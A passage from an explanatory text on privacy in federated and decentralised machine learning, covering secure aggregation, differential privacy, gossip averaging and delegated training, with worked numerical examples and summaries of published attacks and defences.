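Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so they have to agree on masks by sending messages through the master without revealing the masks to it. They can do this with Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. A picks the secret number 7, raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. B picks 3 and sends 10, the remainder of 5³. A then raises 10 to the seventh power, B raises 17 to the third, and both get a remainder of 14 when they divide by 23. The master has seen only 17 and 10. With numbers of realistic size, it can't feasibly work out the secrets from these.

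A and B each use 14 as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which expands it into a mask for millions of parameters, so they never have to send the mask.

A malicious master could give A its own public number instead of B's. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk for phones, which have no independent way of recognising each other. Five hospitals could detect the swap by comparing their public numbers by telephone.

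### When a node drops out

If C's connection fails after the nodes have agreed on their masks, the master receives only 7 and 5. These add up to 12, but A's and B's actual values add up to 11. The extra 1 is the sum of the masks they share with C, −2 and +3.

To prepare for dropouts, each node splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to every other node. As with the points on a curve in Lagrange coding, any t shares are enough to recover the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If node C drops out, the other nodes give the master their shares of C's key, which the master uses to work out C's masks and remove them.

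But C's message may only be late. If the 8 arrives after the master has worked out C's masks, the master can remove them and read the 9. To prevent this, each node adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. If C's private mask is 6, C sends 14. The other nodes release shares of C's private mask if its message arrives in time and shares of its key otherwise, but never both, so the private mask still hides the 9 if the 14 arrives late.

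A dishonest master could tell some nodes that C dropped out and others that it didn't, and try to collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues make this harder by raising t. With 100 nodes, they require more than 50 shares if the master is honest but curious, about 67 if it may lie about dropouts, and 80 if it can also read the memory of some nodes. Higher thresholds make rounds more likely to fail, since a round that needs 80 nodes fails if more than 20 drop out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds another check in its protocol for recordings of brain activity. The nodes exchange signed confirmations of who is still active, and stop if any node appears as both active and dropped.

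The threshold also limits collusion. If t nodes collude with the master, they have enough shares to unmask every node. No protocol can stop colluding parties, however few, from subtracting their own numbers from the sum.

### What it costs

For 1,024 nodes with about a million 16-bit numbers each, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that every node sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the longer masked numbers, not from keys. A sum of 1,024 numbers can be 1,024 times as large as any one of them, so each masked number needs 26 bits instead of 16, which alone increases the data by a factor of 1.63.

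The number of pairs is a bigger problem, because 1,000 nodes form almost 500,000 of them. SecAgg+, a version from 2020, reduces the number by having each node share masks with only a few randomly chosen neighbours. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has used SecAgg+ to train Gboard's language models, which have millions of parameters, on thousands of phones per round.

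The nodes also have to wait for each other. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists five exchanges of messages in the original protocol, and a phone that drops out during any of them causes extra work. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work designed the final exchange, which removes the masks, for the worst possible combination of dropouts. The paper proposes a scheme that sends only as much as the actual dropouts require.

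### One message per node

If ten phones become available every second, it takes over 15 minutes to gather 10,000 of them, and the first may have gone by the time the last arrive. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, use this example to argue for "one-shot" protocols, in which each node sends one message and can then leave. Willow, which appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, relies on a committee of helpers:

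1. The committee publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it.
2. Each node encrypts its update with a fresh key of its own, encrypts that key for the committee, and sends both to the master.
3. The master adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. The committee decrypts the sum of the keys, which lets the master decrypt the sum of the updates.

In a simplified version, three nodes hold the values 4, 7 and 9 and encrypt them by adding the keys 30, 50 and 12. The master receives 34, 57 and 21, which add up to 112. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 92, and the master subtracts this from 112 to get 20, the sum of the nodes' values. The committee handles only short keys, so its work doesn't grow with the size of the model.

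The owners now have to trust that most of the committee is honest, because a majority working with the master could decrypt a single node's update. The committee can consist of phones, or a second company can replace it. Willow also needs much more computation than some earlier protocols. The master spends about 0.4 seconds checking each node's message, compared with 2.5 milliseconds per node in Flamingo, an earlier protocol with a committee. But it can check many messages in parallel, and Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that the cost for a million nodes is less than 50 US cents.

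A malicious master might try to have the committee decrypt one node's key instead of the sum, so Willow needs somebody to check the addition. This work grows with the number of nodes, but *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to under a second for 8 million nodes. It also closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

Mehmood and colleagues propose DisAgg, in which each phone splits the update itself into shares for a small group of other phones, called helpers, which add up the shares they receive. They report that DisAgg is 4.6 times faster than OPA, another one-shot protocol, with 100,000 phones and 100,000 numbers per update. However, the helpers have to handle far more data than Willow's committee, and the security analysis assumes an honest-but-curious master.

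One-shot aggregation has moved beyond research. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system for usage statistics from Android phones that combines a new aggregation protocol with trusted execution environments. Another approach splits each contribution between independent servers whose operators promise not to collude. In *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, Geoghegan and Jones (2026) report that their service of this kind, Divvi Up, processes billions of contributions from applications including Firefox. Divvi Up collects statistics and doesn't train models, so it shows that the method works at scale for messages much shorter than a model update.

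### What the master can still find out

Secure aggregation leaves the sum and every version of the global model exposed, which is all that the attack by a fellow participant needs.

The master can also try to work out a single node's update by changing which nodes take part. If A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the sums are 20 and 11, and the difference is C's update, 9. In real training the updates change between rounds, so the difference only approximates C's update, though the approximation could be close at a low learning rate.

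The master can learn a node's update more directly by filling the round with fake nodes, which is called a Sybil attack. If it controls 999 of 1,000 nodes, it can subtract their updates from the total and read the last one exactly. Requiring a minimum number of participants doesn't prevent this, because the fake nodes count towards the minimum. Willow doesn't prevent it either, and Daly and colleagues call a scalable defence an open problem.

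A malicious master could also send different models to different nodes. If every node but one receives a model whose units never activate, those nodes return gradients of zero, so the sum is the remaining node's update. Before releasing any shares, the nodes can detect this by comparing fingerprints of the models they received.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is for one-shot protocols. An abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, IACR (2025), presents a rival protocol called TACITA and says that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the aggregation, so they offer differential privacy at best. TACITA needs a trustworthy register of every participant's public key, which five hospitals could easily set up. But if the company acting as master runs the register for phones, it could presumably register fake phones too. *Securing Private Federated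 Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) instead proposes having a trusted execution environment choose nodes at random to audit the server.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two versions of a dataset, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from one of them. A training procedure M, including its random noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

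P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor rises to about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. The δ allows for rare exceptions, so it should be tiny.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker initially thinks a patient is equally likely to be in the data or not. If we ignore δ, the attacker can guess correctly at most 52 per cent of the time when ε is 0.1 and 73 per cent when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit is above 99.99 per cent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

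To achieve differential privacy, a trainer limits the size of each contribution, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. For example, a phone's update of (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the limit is 2.5, the trainer halves the update to (1.5, 2), which is called clipping. The trainer then adds a random number to each entry, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of, say, 2.5. If the draws are 1.9 and −3.1, the result is (3.4, −1.1).

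The noise makes that single update almost useless. But if the trainer sums 10,000 clipped updates, adds the noise once and divides by 10,000, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.00025.

Training takes many rounds, and each one reveals a little more. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, makes it easier to keep count. Its single parameter, ρ, limits how easily anyone can tell M(D) from M(D′). Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, must be at most ρα for every α greater than 1. With normally distributed noise,

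ρ = (clipping limit)² / (2 × (standard deviation of the noise)²)

In the example, that is 2.5² / (2 × 2.5²) = 0.5. The values add up across rounds, so a phone that takes part in 100 such rounds would have a total of 50. To keep the total at 0.5, the trainer would need to add ten times as much noise in each round. A total of ρ also guarantees an ε of at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which is 7.3 if ρ is 0.5 and δ is one in ten billion.

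By 2024, Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy. Daly and colleagues report ρ from 0.0144 to 1.86, and ε from 0.994 to 13.69, for the same δ. An ε of 13.69 allows a factor of nearly 900,000, which is a very weak guarantee, but this is a worst-case limit and real attackers may learn much less.

### Why one doesn't replace the other

Secure aggregation provides input privacy but not output privacy. Apart from rounding, the average is the same as it would be without secure aggregation, so the global model memorises just as much about a hospital's patients. Noise that the firm adds to the average provides output privacy, but without secure aggregation the firm still sees each hospital's exact update.

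Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about a whole group. If most of a hospital's patients have diabetes, that is still true after one patient leaves, so a guarantee for individual patients doesn't stop anyone from finding this out. Secure aggregation helps a little by making it harder to tell which hospital the pattern came from.

### Who adds the noise

The master can add the noise, each node can add enough to protect itself, or the nodes can each add a little and combine their updates through secure aggregation. The last method is called distributed differential privacy. For 10,000 phones, with the clipping limit and noise from the example:

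| Who adds the noise | Noise in each phone's message | Noise in the average | Whom the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master, once | None | 0.00025 | The master, with the updates and with adding the noise |
| Each phone, for itself | 2.5 | 0.025 | Nobody beyond its own phone and software |
| All phones together, under secure aggregation | 0.025 | 0.00025 | The aggregation protocol, and enough other phones |

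Independent noise partly cancels out, so the noise in a sum of 10,000 messages is only 100 times as large as in one message. This is why the average is 100 times noisier when each phone protects its own message than when a trusted master adds the noise, while phones that work together can keep the noise as low as the master would.

The joint method depends on the other phones adding their share of the noise. If a tenth of them drop out, the total noise falls from 2.5 to 2.37, and the guarantee weakens. To compensate, each phone would have to add about 5 per cent more noise from the start, or 41 per cent more if up to half might drop out or cheat. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings privately, also adds extra noise to allow for dropouts and malicious nodes. A successful Sybil attack removes nearly all of the protection, because the master then sees the victim's update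 with noise of only 0.025.

In practice, joint noise hasn't matched a trusted master. Daly and colleagues explain that the best methods either choose participants at random, which is hard to do securely across phones, or track the noise across rounds. Google used joint noise for a model that helps Android users select text, but the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee, and Google relied on tests for memorised secrets. The Gboard figures for ε assume that Google's server adds the noise honestly. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system, which moves that step into trusted execution environments so that outsiders can check it.

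The choice is easier for hospitals because each has many patients. Suppose five hospitals with 2,000 patients each clip every patient's contribution to 2.5, and each add noise of 2.5 to their own sum. The noise in the overall average is then 0.00056, only 2.2 times what a trusted master would need. Each hospital can therefore protect individual patients before sending anything to the master, with a modest loss of accuracy. However, the master can still learn about each hospital's patients as a group unless the hospitals also use secure aggregation.

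### How much accuracy noise costs

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, measured both the accuracy of image classifiers with noisy gradients and how well attackers could reconstruct the pictures. Their similarity score is 1 for identical pictures. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs:

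| Noise scale | Accuracy | Similarity, early attack (GI) | Similarity, newer attack (CI-Net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The lighter noise lowered accuracy by four percentage points, and the newer attack still recovered the pictures almost perfectly. Someone who had tested only the early attack would have thought the lighter noise protected them. On chest X-rays, the same two levels of noise lowered accuracy by about six points, and the newer attack's score fell from 0.95 to 0.80 with the lighter noise and 0.18 with the heavier.

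These networks use an activation function that makes such attacks easier, so the scores probably overstate the danger for ordinary networks. The noise levels also aren't values of ε, so the table doesn't show how much a given formal guarantee would reduce performance.

Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, which kept accuracy at 90.3 per cent and reduced the newer attack's score to 0.24. They prove this gives the same differential privacy as ordinary noise, but only if no record's gradient is much larger than the average. Unusual patients, who are often the easiest to identify, could break that assumption.

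### Hidden updates and sabotage

If C sends 900 instead of 9, the sum is 911. A master that sees individual updates can spot the false one and leave it out. With secure aggregation, it can see that the total is wrong but not which node caused the error. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that an attacker can then submit any erroneous parameters. A more careful attacker would make a small change that plants a hidden flaw in the model without making the total look odd.

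Clipping alone doesn't solve this, because under secure aggregation the nodes must clip their own updates, and a saboteur can skip that step. Some protocols therefore require each node to prove that its masked update is within the limit, without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines checks on the inputs with protection against groups of malicious nodes that try to disrupt the aggregation. A size limit would stop the 900, but not a harmful update of normal size.

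The master could also divide the nodes into random groups and compare the groups' sums. With 100 nodes in ten groups, one very bad update makes its group's sum stand out, and the master can drop that group. Smaller groups make sabotage easier to find but hide each node's update among fewer others.

More thorough checks require someone to compute on the hidden updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) gives this job to two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. The others may collude, and some nodes may send poisoned updates. This could suit banks or hospitals that can each nominate a server. Phone users have little say in who runs the servers, so they would have to trust the company's choice.

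### Choosing a protection

The choice becomes easier if the owner first names the observer, then what that observer sees, and then the harm to prevent. Only after that does it make sense to pick a protection, together with a test that would show it failing:

| Observer | What it sees | Harm | Protection | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious master | Individual updates | It reconstructs a record | Secure aggregation | Record everything the master receives in a trial and try to isolate a known update |
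| Master that admits fake nodes | A sum with one real update | The same | Enough noise from each node, or independent control of admission | Run a round in which testers control every node but one |
| Another node | Changes in the global model | It recovers sentences | Noise in the average, and larger rounds | Plant made-up sentences and run the attack by a fellow participant |
| Recipient | The final model | It finds out who was in the data | Differential privacy | Run membership inference on records known to be in or out |
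| Competitor | The final model | It learns about a hospital's patients as a group | Restricting who gets the model | Train with and without that hospital's data and compare |
| Saboteur | The global model, and its own update | It spoils the model | Size limits, group comparisons or an independent checker | Submit a harmful update of normal size |

The tests should use the strongest attack available, as Ren and Zhang's results show. Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe, since a better attack may appear later, but failing one can be conclusive. If a system's stated ε is 1 and an attacker reliably identifies members 90 per cent of the time in a balanced test, well above the limit of 73 per cent, then the stated ε is wrong. The noise may be too small, or the software may have miscounted the rounds.

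## Many owners and no master

If five hospitals can't agree on a master they all trust, they can train without one. With D-PSGD, every node starts from the same parameters and repeats three steps:

1. It takes a gradient step on a mini-batch of its own records.
2. It sends the resulting model to its neighbours, meaning the nodes it has a direct link to, and receives theirs.
3. It averages these models with its own and starts the next round from the result.

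This is called gossip averaging because information reaches distant nodes only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. The literature has many names for the whole arrangement, including "serverless", "device-to-device" and "swarm" learning (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, *Decentralized Federated Learning*, 2023).

As a formula, node i computes

new θᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (θⱼ − η gⱼ)

Here gⱼ is the gradient that node j computed on its own records, and the mixing weight wᵢⱼ is the share that node i gives to node j's model. The weight is zero if i and j have no link. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual conditions: no weight is negative, two neighbours give each other the same weight, and each node's weights add up to 1. Together they give every node the same influence on the eventual average.

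### Two rounds on a line

Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, are connected in a line with B in the middle. They hold the numbers 9, 0 and 18, whose average is 9. This example leaves out the gradients to show only the averaging. Each node gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour's number and the remaining weight to its own, which is 2/3 for A and C and 1/3 for B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 18 |
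| After round 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| After round 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

In round 1, A computes 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 0 = 6. A and C are then each 3 away from the average, and after round 2 they are each 2 away. Every further round removes a third of the remaining gap.

The choice of weights affects the value the nodes settle on. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) studies a version in which each node takes the plain average of its own model and its neighbours'. On this line, plain averages would settle at about 7.7 instead of 9, because B's number enters three averages and each of the others enters only two.

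The factor of 2/3 by which the gap shrinks is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, ignoring signs. Its distance from 1, here 1/3, is the spectral gap. A larger spectral gap means faster agreement, and its size depends heavily on the network's shape. The table compares several arrangements of 36 nodes, with equal weights on all links. In a torus, the nodes form a grid whose opposite edges join up, so each has four neighbours.

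| Network | Messages per round | Rounds to halve the most stubborn disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 70 | 273 |
| Ring | 72 | 68 |
| Torus | 144 | 3 |
| All nodes linked to each other | 1,260 | Full agreement after 1 |
| All nodes linked to a master | 72 | Full agreement after 1 |

Using a master therefore keeps total traffic very low, but the master has to handle all 72 messages, while each node in the torus sends four and receives four. Li and colleagues treat the last row as a special case of peer-to-peer training in which the network is a star with the master at its centre.

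In real training, the nodes never agree completely, because every gradient step pushes their models apart again. The version of D-PSGD that Guo and colleagues describe ends by averaging all the nodes' models. Without a master, the nodes need extra rounds of gossip to compute this average, or someone has to collect the models.

### What the neighbours see

*A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023), which now covers work up to early 2026, gives the main reasons for removing the master. Nobody has to trust a single party with every update, and a single failure doesn't necessarily stop the training. The second advantage depends on how the participants are connected, though. If A, B and C are connected in a line and B fails, A and C can't reach each other.

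The nodes also lose the natural place to combine updates before anyone else sees them. Instead, each node sends its own model straight to its neighbours. If A, B and C are hospitals, C's exposure is:

| Party | C's raw data | C's individual updates | Global model during training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (neighbour) | No | C's model in every round, just after C's gradient step | No single version exists; B sees all three local models | Yes |
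| A (distant node) | No | Only as part of the mixture in B's model | No single version exists; A sees its own model and B's | Yes |

Researchers disagree about how much protection A's more distant position gives C, and whether it makes up for what B can see.

### The case that privacy improves

*Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (Cyffers and Bellet, 2020) made the first formal case that decentralisation can improve privacy. When participants trust nobody, each usually adds enough noise to protect itself from an observer who sees everything it sends. A peer-to-peer network has no such observer, so the paper's "network differential privacy" requires only that the messages one participant sends and receives reveal little about anyone else.

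In the simplest design, the users form a ring and pass round a token that holds a running total. Each user adds a number to the total, but only one user in every n − 1 also adds noise, where n is the number of users. That is enough because each user sees the token only once per lap, and fresh noise has been added by then. With 100 users, the error in the total is about a tenth of what it would be if everyone added noise, and about the same as with a trusted master.

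The ring is vulnerable to collusion. If the users just before and just after a victim compare the token values they saw, the difference is the victim's number, often with no noise. Cyffers and Bellet also analyse a token that moves at random among users who are all linked to one another. This design can tolerate a few colluders, but with a weaker guarantee.

*Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from token passing to gossip averaging. Each node adds noise to its number once, before gossip begins. The privacy loss between two nodes falls as their distance in the network grows. If a node in a network of 1,000 takes part in 50 exchanges, the other nodes' average privacy loss to it is a twentieth of what the standard analysis gives. This average isn't a guarantee for any one of them. A node's direct neighbours receive its first noisy number before any mixing, so its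 guarantee against them is no better than in the standard analysis.

*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives guarantees for the same setting using a different measure of privacy loss. All these guarantees rely on added noise, so they don't show that ordinary gossip averaging is private.

### The case that it gets worse

Pasquini and colleagues attacked D-PSGD run without noise and found two sources of leakage. One is that each node's model fits its own records and its neighbours' records best. In a line of nodes using plain averages, a direct neighbour's update arrives at 1/2 of its strength, and the update of a node four links away at 1/54. The models that neighbours exchange therefore reveal more about their senders' records than a global model would. In tests on image classifiers, membership inference worked better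 on these models than on the global model in federated learning, until the nodes' models were nearly identical.

Adding links reduces this leak but makes the other one worse, because an attacker with more neighbours has more models to compare. Suppose V has only two neighbours, an attacker A and an honest node U, which are also linked to each other. In one round V, A and U send out 6, 3 and 9. V starts the next round from the average, 6, which A can calculate because it has all three numbers. V then takes a gradient step and sends 5.7. A subtracts 6 to get V's gradient step, −0.3, and can use it for gradient inversion just as a master could.

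A malicious node can also use those links to replace V's model. Suppose V averages its own value, 6, with the values it receives from U and A. If U sends 9 and A wants the average to be 100, A waits for U's message and sends 285, because (6 + 9 + 285) / 3 = 100. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack. They used it to plant parameters that made V's next gradient reveal more of V's pictures. A limit on the size of the values sent would block 285 here, but in their tests one defence of this general kind only hampered the attack.

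Both attacks require the attacker to be linked to all of the victim's neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is easy to arrange, since many systems let nodes choose their own neighbours. A node linked to every other node is as powerful as a master, and there may be several such nodes.

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) that an attacker need not be the victim's neighbour. Two of the three had previously worked on the formal case for decentralisation. In the three-node line, for example, A receives 0 from B in the first round and 9 in the second. A knows that this 9 is the average of A's own 9, B's 0 and C's number, so A can work out that C's number is 27 − 9 − 0 = 18 without ever exchanging a message with C.

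In a larger network, the attacker gets another equation of this kind from every message. Gradients change from round to round, but the attacker treats each node's gradient as roughly constant and looks for the values that best fit all the messages. El Mrini and colleagues tested this on a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end. With a simple image classifier, the attacker recovered informative pictures from nodes up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network, the limit was 26 links.

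The tests favoured the attacker in several ways. Each node had a single picture, and the attacker knew the whole network and all its weights. The simple classifier was already close to its final state, and the convolutional network used a learning rate of one in a million, so the gradients hardly changed. A hospital that trains on large batches at an ordinary learning rate would be much harder to attack. Still, the experiment shows that distance alone does not protect a node.

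The equations depend only on the network and its weights, so the organisers can work out before training which nodes would be exposed if the nodes only did averaging. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) proves that if each node sees only sums over its neighbours, exact reconstruction is impossible in a certain class of networks, even when some nodes collude.

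Secure aggregation can produce those sums, but it isn't enough in every network. El Mrini and colleagues note that a slightly modified version of their attack still works, treating the attacker as if it had only one neighbour. Pasquini and colleagues note that an attacker with two nodes can connect both to the same neighbours but only one to the victim, then subtract one sum from the other to isolate the victim's contribution.

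### Which attackers to compare

In *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) replied to Pasquini and colleagues by calculating how much an attacker learns about the average node's gradient. Without secure aggregation, a curious master sees every gradient, while a curious node sees only its neighbours'. In the torus of 36 nodes, that is 4 of the other 35, or 11 per cent. With secure aggregation, a curious node learns more than a curious master, because the master sees only the sum of all the gradients, while the node sees a sum over a few neighbours, which hides each neighbour's gradient less well.

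The calculation leaves out what an attacker can learn from later rounds, which El Mrini and colleagues exploit. It also averages over attackers. In federated learning, only the master receives an owner's update, but in the torus four neighbours do. A curious master exposes all 36 owners and a curious neighbour exposes only four, but any of the 36 nodes might be curious. Whether removing the master helps therefore depends on whether the owners trust the company running it less than they trust each other.

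Although Ji and colleagues say that Pasquini's team assumed an honest master, the earlier paper also compares peers with a curious one. Pasquini's team concede that only a peer with enough links matches a curious master, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, studied networks whose links change during training. Most of their tests used 150 nodes. With two fixed neighbours per node, membership inference was right 72.0 to 98.8 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When nodes kept swapping places in the network, the range fell to 67.0 to 94.6 per cent and the models became more accurate. Ten changing neighbours per node gave about the same results as 25 fixed ones, with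 40 per cent as many messages.

They attribute this to faster mixing. A node whose neighbours keep changing spreads its influence sooner, so each model contains less that is specific to one owner. Attacks were more successful when the owners' data differed, even with changing neighbours. This suggests a greater risk for hospitals with different kinds of patients.

These figures are for an attacker who sees every node's model and uses the victims' data to help tune the attack, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Assuming that the attacker sees every model also hides a disadvantage of changing neighbours. A node that meets 20 others during training shows its model to 20 parties instead of two. El Mrini and colleagues warn that this could let attackers reconstruct data from more nodes directly, and the gradient attack by Pasquini's team needs only two consecutive rounds next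 to a victim.

Li and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that the training protocol matters more than the network's shape. Everything described so far uses what they call separate aggregation, in which nodes train and then average their models. In joint optimisation, the nodes together minimise the sum of their losses, under the condition that neighbours' models are equal. Each link carries a correction that pulls the models at its two ends together. A node trains on its own loss plus these corrections, and sends its neighbours new corrections instead of its model. The nodes can hide their gradients by adding noise in directions that don't affect the final result, so this protection need not reduce accuracy.

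This could explain part of the dispute, since Pasquini and colleagues attacked separate aggregation, while a 2024 paper by Wenrui Yu and others found a privacy advantage for peers that use joint optimisation. But Yu co-wrote the survey, and the survey's first author, Qiongxiu Li, also worked on Yu's paper and the reply by Ji's team. The survey's convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex loss (one with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have. Systems with a master can also use joint optimisation, as the survey's examples show, so the argument is better evidence for changing the protocol than for removing the master.

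For a small group, a practical answer is to link every node to every other and use secure aggregation. Pasquini and colleagues accept that this is as private as federated learning against honest-but-curious peers, but object that it destroys the efficiency of peer-to-peer training. Five hospitals would need 20 model-sized messages per round, compared with 10 in federated learning, plus the overhead of the cryptography. They could probably manage that, but 10,000 phones would need nearly 100 million messages instead of 20,000.

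### Who takes over the master's other duties

Somebody still has to choose the model, admit members and decide when a round starts. *DISCO* (Vignoud, Rousset and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for training models in a web browser, with or without a master. In the version without a master, a server still assigns participants their identities, waits until enough are ready, and sends them the information they need to connect. Each participant then connects to all the others and exchanges updates with them directly, optionally using secret sharing.

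The server never receives an update, but its operator can see who takes part and when. The server also introduces participants to each other, so a malicious operator could presumably mount a Sybil attack by introducing one participant only to fake peers. Whoever creates a training task sets the model, the noise and the minimum number of participants. A hospital network can run its own copy of the platform and admit only listed members.

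Blockchain designs, one of the two families in the survey by Gabrielli and colleagues, handle these duties with a shared ledger copied across many machines. Programs on the ledger can register members, publish the task and record which updates count. The volunteer network Psyche uses the Solana blockchain for this coordination. No single operator can quietly change the list of members, although whoever writes the programs still sets the rules. The ledger is a bad place for updates computed from private records, because everyone with a copy can read them and they are very hard to delete. Nodes can instead record a short fingerprint of each update on the ledger and send the update another way.

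Rejecting harmful updates is harder to hand over to the nodes. Each node has to protect itself, typically by giving less weight to neighbours whose models look unusual. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this makes a node's model depend more on the node's own records, so it reveals more about them to the neighbours that receive it.

The nodes can also take turns as master. Over 50 rounds, each of five hospitals would combine everyone's updates ten times. If one hospital goes offline, another can take its turn. No hospital sees the others' updates in every round, but all five see them in ten rounds each, which may be enough for an attack. With secure aggregation, the hospital acting as master would see only the sum of the updates.

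## When the data owner does not do the training

A smartwatch can record its wearer's movements and heart rate but may lack the memory or battery to train a model. The wearer can still join a federation if the watch passes the work to a phone, a box in the home or a cloud server. The data then has many owners, as in federated learning, but workers train the model, as they do when a company rents a cluster. Classifying systems only by who owns the data groups this arrangement with ordinary federated learning, although a worker may see far more than a master would.

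*SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "delegated federated learning" for cases where someone other than the data owner carries out a necessary part of the training and the result counts as the owner's contribution. The term doesn't cover passing on messages, choosing participants or averaging finished updates.

If a cloud company trains on the watches' readable records and a different firm acts as master, the exposure table is:

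| Party | Raw data | Individual updates | Global model during training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wearer (data owner) | Their own | Their own, if the worker returns it | Only if the watch receives it | Usually |
| Cloud company (worker) | All the records it trains on | All those it computes | Every version | All but the last averaging |
| Master | None | All, with the sender known | Every version | Yes |

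The worker's row matters much less if the worker is the wearer's own phone, because the same person then controls both devices. It matters most if the worker is also the master, as in several of the systems Alkharsh and colleagues examined.

### An audit of 29 systems

Alkharsh and colleagues searched for systems published since 2020 and found 29 that fit their definition. The worker does all the training in 10 of them, and the owner does part of it in the other 19. For each system, they asked what the worker can learn, whether anyone can check that it did its assigned work, and whether the owner's device can handle the work left to it.

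The records for the ten fully delegated systems show that in six of them, the worker reads the owner's data in plaintext. Three of those six run the training as short jobs on a commercial cloud platform, which loads the data and labels unencrypted. Each owner's data is kept separate from the other owners', so these systems are still nominally federated, but the data no longer stays with its owner.

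The other four hide the records with a trusted execution environment, homomorphic encryption, secret sharing or a quantum protocol. In WW-FL, the secret-sharing system, owners split their records into shares for a cluster of servers, which train on the shares, and other servers combine the clusters' results. WW-FL was the only system of the 29 with evidence that a result belongs to the current round, that the servers did the prescribed work, and that failing a check has consequences. Many of the 29 publications propose delegation for weak devices, but none shows that a small device can take part, because none reports both the owner's peak memory use and its network traffic.

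Alkharsh and colleagues counted only what each publication describes or measures, so a gap in their table doesn't prove that a system is insecure or too expensive. Their sample also leans towards work on security and privacy. It shows which guarantees researchers tend to leave out, but not how common the gaps are in commercial products.

### An error signal in the clear

Alkharsh and colleagues then ran two experiments on their own small network. Three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) served as the owners, a workstation as the worker, and an older computer as the master. The data came from people who wore motion sensors during 12 kinds of activity.

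In one experiment, a linear model predicted heart rate as a weighted sum of 12 sensor readings plus a constant. One of the three data owners encrypted its readings and heart rates homomorphically and delegated all its training, while the other two did their own.

To compute a gradient, the worker needs the model's error on each record, which is the prediction minus the true value. In one version of the experiment, the master decrypted these errors and returned them to the worker unencrypted. The weights and the constant all started at zero, so every first prediction was zero, and a heart rate of 120 gave an error of 0 − 120 = −120. The worker could therefore read every heart rate in the first round, correct to about ten decimal places, although the owner had encrypted them all.

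The sensor readings were harder to recover. Once the worker knows the heart rate, each later error gives it one equation about the 12 readings. After five rounds, its reconstruction had an overall error of 8 per cent. The magnetometer readings were within 2 per cent, but the gyroscope readings were almost entirely wrong. The worker also had to know which error belonged to which record. When the researchers shuffled the records separately in every round, the worker could not reconstruct the readings at all, though the heart rates still leaked in the first round.

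Starting from weights other than zero would have prevented the direct leak of heart rates, and it also made the readings much harder to recover. Keeping the errors encrypted gave more thorough protection, because the worker saw nothing it could read and its guesses about the wearer's activity were no better than chance. It was also faster, at 3.2 seconds per round instead of 4.9, so decrypting the errors had no advantage in this set-up.

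The encryption worked in both versions. The leak came from a value that the protocol computed from the encrypted records and then revealed, so an owner who checks only whether the records are encrypted would miss it.

### What delegation costs the owner

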